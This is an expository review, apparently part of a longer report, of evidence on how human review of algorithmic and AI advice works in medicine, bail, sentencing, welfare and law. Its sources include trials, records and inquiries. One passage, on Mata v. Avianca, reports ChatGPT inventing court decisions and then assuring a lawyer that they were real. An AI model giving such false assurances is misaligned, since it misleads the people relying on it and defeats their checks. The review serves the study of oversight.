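Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested the chatbot PreA with 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or not to use it, and analysed 2,069 of them. Patients who used the chatbot alone had shorter consultations than those who didn't use it (3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4) and found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Help from an assistant made no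 significant difference, but the assistants didn't check the chatbot's advice, so this result doesn't show that human review is unnecessary.

Tao and colleagues tried to prevent automation bias and then looked for it. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which kept them from pasting it into their notes. Afterwards, the team used 876 notes from the three groups to train software to tell whether a note came from a visit with a PreA report. The software did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly either.

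Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence that the reports had no influence. If a specialist accepted a wrong diagnosis from PreA in one visit out of 50, the notes as a group would look almost the same. The specialists reported some influence, and 63 of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions valued its diagnostic suggestions.

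The diagnoses in PreA's reports agreed with the specialists' notes in 67% of cases. In most of the others, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis. Agreement could mean that the specialist followed the chatbot or that both were independently right or wrong. Nobody established the correct diagnoses, so the trial's catch rate and false override rate can't be calculated. Experts rated PreA's reports above the specialists' notes, but they compared only cases in which the two agreed or the specialist had recorded no diagnosis. That excludes the disagreements, where errors by either side would be easiest to find.

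Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. That may be enough to pick up a patient's history, but it leaves little time to question a diagnosis.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner (whom the researchers also call a judge) decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a fixed formula that uses age, criminal history and the current charge to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly chose half of the hearings in which the judge would see it.

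Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. These figures follow from their counts:

| | Judge does not see the recommendation | Judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge requires bail when the formula recommends it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge releases without bail when the formula recommends it | 85% | 89% |

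The recommendation had some influence, but the judge still rejected about half of the recommendations for bail. Automation bias was clearly not overwhelming here.

Judging whether the decisions improved is harder. If a judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the randomisation. Take an invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group:

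| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then reoffended | 150 | 140 |
| Released without bail, did not reoffend | 570 | 560 |

Judges given the score made ten fewer mistaken releases, but also ten fewer correct ones. Both groups should contain the same number of people who would not reoffend, so ten more of those people must have had to pay bail needlessly when judges had the score. The total number of errors is therefore the same in both groups, even though nobody can identify the ten people.

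This method showed no significant change in the judge's error rate in the real cases. The team also used the data to estimate a range for how well the formula would have performed if it had made every decision alone. It would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. For violent crime, the judge's unaided decisions were better if a needless bail order was counted as at least about a third as bad as a mistaken release. If it was counted as less bad than that, the team could not tell from the data which was better. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge, but that result is weak evidence about current models.

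These interim data came from about 40% of the trial's cases. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), describes modest changes in decisions and none in outcomes. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released without bail fell from 58% to 45% when officials saw the assessment. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with the assessment and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

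Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations: the assessment distinguished poorly between people who would miss court or reoffend and people who wouldn't, and bail itself may have prevented very little. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of bail. If so, even a perfect score could have improved the outcome in at most about one case in 20. It would also mean that many of the bail decisions that Ben-Michael and colleagues count as correct prevented nothing, because the person would have reoffended either way.

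The trial may slightly understate the score's effect, because the same officials heard cases with and without it. What they learned from the score in some cases could have influenced their decisions in the others.

### How far the results carry over

The trials answer different questions about layered oversight:

| Trial | Arrangement | Compared with | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda | A machine checks a person | The same record system without alerts | Do clinicians catch wrong alerts? |
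| MASAI | A machine routes cases and helps people read them | Two radiologists without AI | Which of the machine's two roles produced the gain? |
| PreA | A person checks a machine | Specialists told only the patient's age and sex | Were the diagnoses right? |
| Dane County | A person checks a machine | The same officials without the score | Would a more accurate score help? |

The Penda trial provides a little evidence on how people handle wrong advice, because the panel rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. But a catch rate of around 50% based on 42 errors would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The trial is much more informative about how clinicians respond to correct alerts.

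Even within breast screening, results from one way of combining AI and radiologists cannot stand in for results from another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI with two studies that were not randomised in the same way. In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI system replaced one of two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist read each mammogram with AI support. The pooled gain in detection was 13%, with an interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. The review advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

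Applying MASAI's result to a court would be even riskier. Radiologists look for something already in the image, and a biopsy can soon show whether they were right, whereas a bail official has to predict behaviour that the decision itself may change. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that AI has had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so Dane County doesn't seem to be an exception. Most of that experience is with simple risk scores, though, and a system that summarised the whole case file could influence judges differently.

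None of these four trials removed one safeguard from a layered system that included AI advice. ScreenTrustCAD comes closer, because it compared several combinations of readers on the same mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both met the study's criterion for non-inferiority. Two radiologists plus AI also did better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But the radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the study measures how much the readers' errors overlap but does not show how seeing the AI's answer changes people's behaviour.

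A trial could measure each layer's effect separately by randomising the layers independently. In breast screening, women would be assigned to routing alone, help with detection alone, both or neither. Penda could similarly vary whether officers have to acknowledge a red alert or give a reason for rejecting it. Each patient provides evidence about both layers, so testing two doesn't require twice as many patients, unless the researchers also want to know whether one layer changes the effect of the other.

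Removing human review altogether would often be unethical or illegal. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by estimating how a machine would have done alone, using data from a trial in which people made every decision. The estimate is most precise when people seldom overrule the machine's recommendation to release someone, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

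## Records, surveys and case reports from systems in use

Records from working systems cover conditions that most experiments leave out, such as heavy caseloads, years of habit, and reviewers with careers at stake. But nobody assigned the advice at random, so other explanations are harder to rule out. Records also rarely include the errors that someone caught in time.

### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

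In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls about abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical model has scored most calls from 1 to 20, using records on the family's contact with welfare, health and criminal justice agencies. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the software marks an investigation as mandatory. The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

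After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study errors that arose in real use. They recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those marked because the score was wrong. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these choices, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

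After the launch, the workers' decisions followed the tool's scores more closely than before, so they had not simply ignored it. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

This is a counterexample to automation bias, but a modest one for the mandatory flags. Workers overrode 43% of the wrong flags and up to 34% of the right ones, so they were only somewhat more likely to override a flag when it was wrong. Overriding a right flag isn't always a mistake, because the score leaves out information such as what the caller said. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model should have produced, and nobody knows whether the correct score was accurate for the child.

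The workers had an advantage that many reviewers lack, because the fault corrupted the model's inputs but not the records they could open for themselves. It made the model fail without making the case harder for a person to judge. An error in the family's file could have misled both the workers and the model. The workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well.

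The workers corrected individual cases without finding the fault that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the values used to calculate each score. But they also think workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

### Judges who override risk scores

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines what happened after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were returning to their old habits. A six-month trial would have overstated the policy's lasting effect.

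Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for anyone who scored below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, because the two groups differ little apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

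The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered. Total incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Young people reoffend more, so they get higher risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Many of these overrides were therefore not mistakes about risk. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. An override rate therefore includes disagreements about both the facts and the aims of sentencing,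 so an auditor who counted every override as under-reliance would misunderstand these courts.

Judges also have their own interests to protect. Many told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. A low score can help a judge defend a lenient decision. Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac offer is that a low score protected lenient judges from political attack. Judges can also use scores to defend harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 interview study of judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify harsh pretrial conditions.

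Bail decisions allow a clearer test of whether overrides add useful information, because the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city. They asked how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if each judge had released the same number of people but let the algorithm choose them. For people the judge had detained, they estimated these outcomes from similar defendants who happened to come before other judges.

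The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, a rare example of people and an algorithm doing better together than either would alone.

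Those skilled judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, so neither seniority nor override rate would have identified them. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The less skilled judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The estimates depend on assumptions about the people the judges detained, though Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods. A court that wanted to give its best reviewers more freedom would have to compare outcomes judge by judge.

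Other research also suggests that a court has no single "human layer". In a survey reported in *Judging Risk*, judges were sharply divided over risk assessment in sentencing and varied widely in how they used it. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight US jurisdictions, and points out that the officers who administer the assessments can override them too, so the recommendation a judge receives may already reflect an officer's judgement.

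### Does skill fade with regular use?

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills that they seldom used. The most discussed evidence for this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. After that, the doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and some without:

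| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), however, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, and a heavier workload could lower detection by itself. The bottom row of the table supports this doubt, because even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months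 earlier. Either AI made them less attentive even while it was helping, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to change how closely they look. Following similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped separate these explanations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the colonoscopy evidence does not establish it.

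If the effect is real, it could also make AI look better than it is. A hospital that compared only the two later groups would credit AI with a gain of about three percentage points and miss that its doctors had done better before AI was introduced than in either group.

### Oversight that exists mainly on paper

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. (The article appeared in a journal in 2022.) Green sorted them by what they ask of the human reviewer:

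| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token reviewer |
| Stress the reviewer's discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines "meaningful" |

Green argues that these policies fail to help and also do harm, by reassuring the public about faulty systems and letting vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff.

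Green's objection to the "solely" rules is his strongest, because it follows from their wording. His objection to discretion depends on how well reviewers perform, which varies, and he cites the Allegheny workers as an exception. Some of the court overrides he counts as harmful may also reflect other aims, as in Virginia. But he is right that the policies rarely cite evidence that review works. He proposes requiring agencies to produce such evidence, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

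Records from the US health insurer Cigna suggest that human sign-off can involve very little review. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already picked out the claims by comparing diagnoses with a list of approved tests. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost services. But 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file, let alone assess it. The software applied fixed rules, so the case is evidence about human review rather than the quality of modern AI.

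### Who checks the system after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians before launch, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards.

Yesil's title overstates this finding. A hospital may monitor its system without describing the arrangement in a paper, so the lack of reported oversight in these studies doesn't show that oversight ended. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none that reported such a mechanism would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments reporting one.

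Evans (2026) reviewed 32 guidance documents on software that supports clinical decisions and found none that suggested involving health professionals in surveillance after launch. Research on how to monitor clinical AI is also limited. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline.

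Few developers have tested their systems on patients' outcomes before launch, so monitoring is often the first chance to find out how a system affects patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Lunde could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Three is very few, even though the search may have missed some trials and a tool that just sharpens an image may not need a trial of survival.

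*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where it is unclear who must monitor and correct a clinical AI system. One of its examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

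Staff received seven false alarms for every correct alert, which gives them a reason to dismiss alerts, and most patients with sepsis got no alert. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when an independent team published these results, though a hospital could have calculated the same measures from its own records.

### Blame and the fear of a lawsuit

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She drew on histories of accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both focused on mistakes by operators or pilots who had received confusing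 information from the machinery. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens.

More recent experiments have measured how a jury might assign blame. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes work by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Mock jurors read about a radiologist whom a patient's side was suing for missing an abnormality. In some versions an AI system had flagged it, and in others the AI had missed it too. These are the shares of jurors who sided against the radiologist, from the paper in *NEJM AI*:

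| Missed condition | AI had flagged it | AI had also missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. If real juries reason like this, a radiologist who misses a cancer is safer in court when the AI misses it too. Radiologists then have a reason to accept every AI flag, even ones they believe are false, because a needless scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine". It also weakens human review, because radiologists who fear being sued are less likely to correct the AI's false alarms.

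Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. In a later study by the same team, double-checking the AI's results could also reduce the doctor's legal risk, if the doctor has time. Both studies used simulated cases about a missed diagnosis, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice. Courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice.

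Who is liable when clinical AI harms patients is now a political question. The American Medical Association wants legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products cause harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the association's brief, which gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The association represents doctors, so it has a stake in how liability is assigned. A shield that also covered careless review would remove one reason to review carefully. Making organisations answer for workload and alert settings would place responsibility with those who have the power to change them.

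### What case reports leave out

Official inquiries and court papers are often the only detailed accounts of how several layers failed together. They start from the harm, though, and this invented comparison of two benefit offices shows why they can't supply catch rates:

| | Wrong decisions proposed | Caught by staff | Reached claimants | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
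| Office B | 60 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

An inquiry that traces the people harmed will find 50 at each office. Unless staff recorded the errors they caught, nobody could tell from these cases that office A had far worse software and far better reviewers.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic rather than modern AI. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency.

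Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging her earnings over the whole year puts her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight. She then appears to have left A$1,000 unreported in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and the software calculates a debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, described several safeguards that could have stopped this:

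| Layer on paper | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Legal advice | Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out |
| Checks by staff | The new process dropped the step in which officers routinely asked employers for pay details |
| The recipient's reply | Some people never received the letters, and others could not find payslips from years earlier |
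| Appeals to a tribunal | Tribunal members ruled against averaging, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it on other people |
| The Ombudsman | Departments misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation |

The EDPS's account of the scheme concentrated on staff whose managers rewarded volume. The commission's findings extend to more senior levels of the organisation. The same departments decided what the cabinet and the Ombudsman learned, and whether a tribunal ruling affected more than the case at hand. This weakened all the layers of oversight at once, although they looked independent because they involved lawyers, caseworkers, a tribunal and an outside watchdog. Adding another reviewer inside the department would have done little to fix the problem.

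The scheme also moved checking from trained officers to the people with the least time, information and money to do it. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model learned from past cases but was simple compared with modern AI.

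A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later. The inquiry and other official investigations, together with a 2021 report by Amnesty International, describe these layers:

| Layer on paper | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Risk scores to direct checks | The model counted lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the data protection authority found discriminatory |
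| Review by an official | Officials did not learn why the model had given a file a high score, according to Amnesty |
| In-house legal advice | A senior lawyer advised in 2017 that the authority should compensate a group of parents, but managers did not act on the advice |
| The National Ombudsman | The Ombudsman also called for compensation in 2017, and the authority did not pay it at the time |
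| The courts | Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that a small error could cost a family the whole year's benefit |

An official who receives a file marked as high-risk, with no reason attached, can check little except the family. Any missing receipt or signature can then seem to confirm the score. Similarly, in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who followed false labels produced evidence that seemed to support those labels.

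The scores caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency, and the demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges read the law. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent some parents with trivial errors to officials who demanded everything back. Reviewers at each level, including judges, applied the same harsh rule, so a second or third review could confirm a decision without making it fairer.

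### Invented citations in court

Court filings with invented citations do involve modern AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a document that cited court decisions that did not exist. The judge's ruling and the lawyers' own statements make it possible to follow the error from layer to layer:

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| The lawyer who did the research | He asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and accepted its assurance that they were |
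| The lawyer who signed the filing | He relied on his colleague and did not read the cases |
| The opposing lawyers | They could not find the cases and told the court |
| The judge | He demanded copies, established that the cases were fake and imposed a $5,000 penalty |

Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer added almost no protection, because the same model had given the advice. The second lawyer's signature also added no protection, because that lawyer assumed the first had done the work. The checks that worked were done by people outside the firm, including the opposing lawyers, who had a strong reason to look for mistakes.

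Involving more lawyers does not necessarily catch AI errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

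Courts can also miss invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on decisions that did not exist. The appeals court cancelled the order after the wife challenged it, but by then the error had passed both the lawyer and the judge and taken legal effect.

Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and needs no special judgement, but several trained professionals did not do it. Software could automatically check whether a cited case appears in a legal database. This would not catch a real case that the AI had misdescribed, so someone still has to read the cases.

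Lists of court filings that cite invented cases have grown long, but they include only the filings in which somebody noticed the problem. They omit invented cases that no one looked up and those that a lawyer deleted before filing. A court could measure how often invented cases get past lawyers by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. Measuring how many the lawyers caught would also require their drafts.
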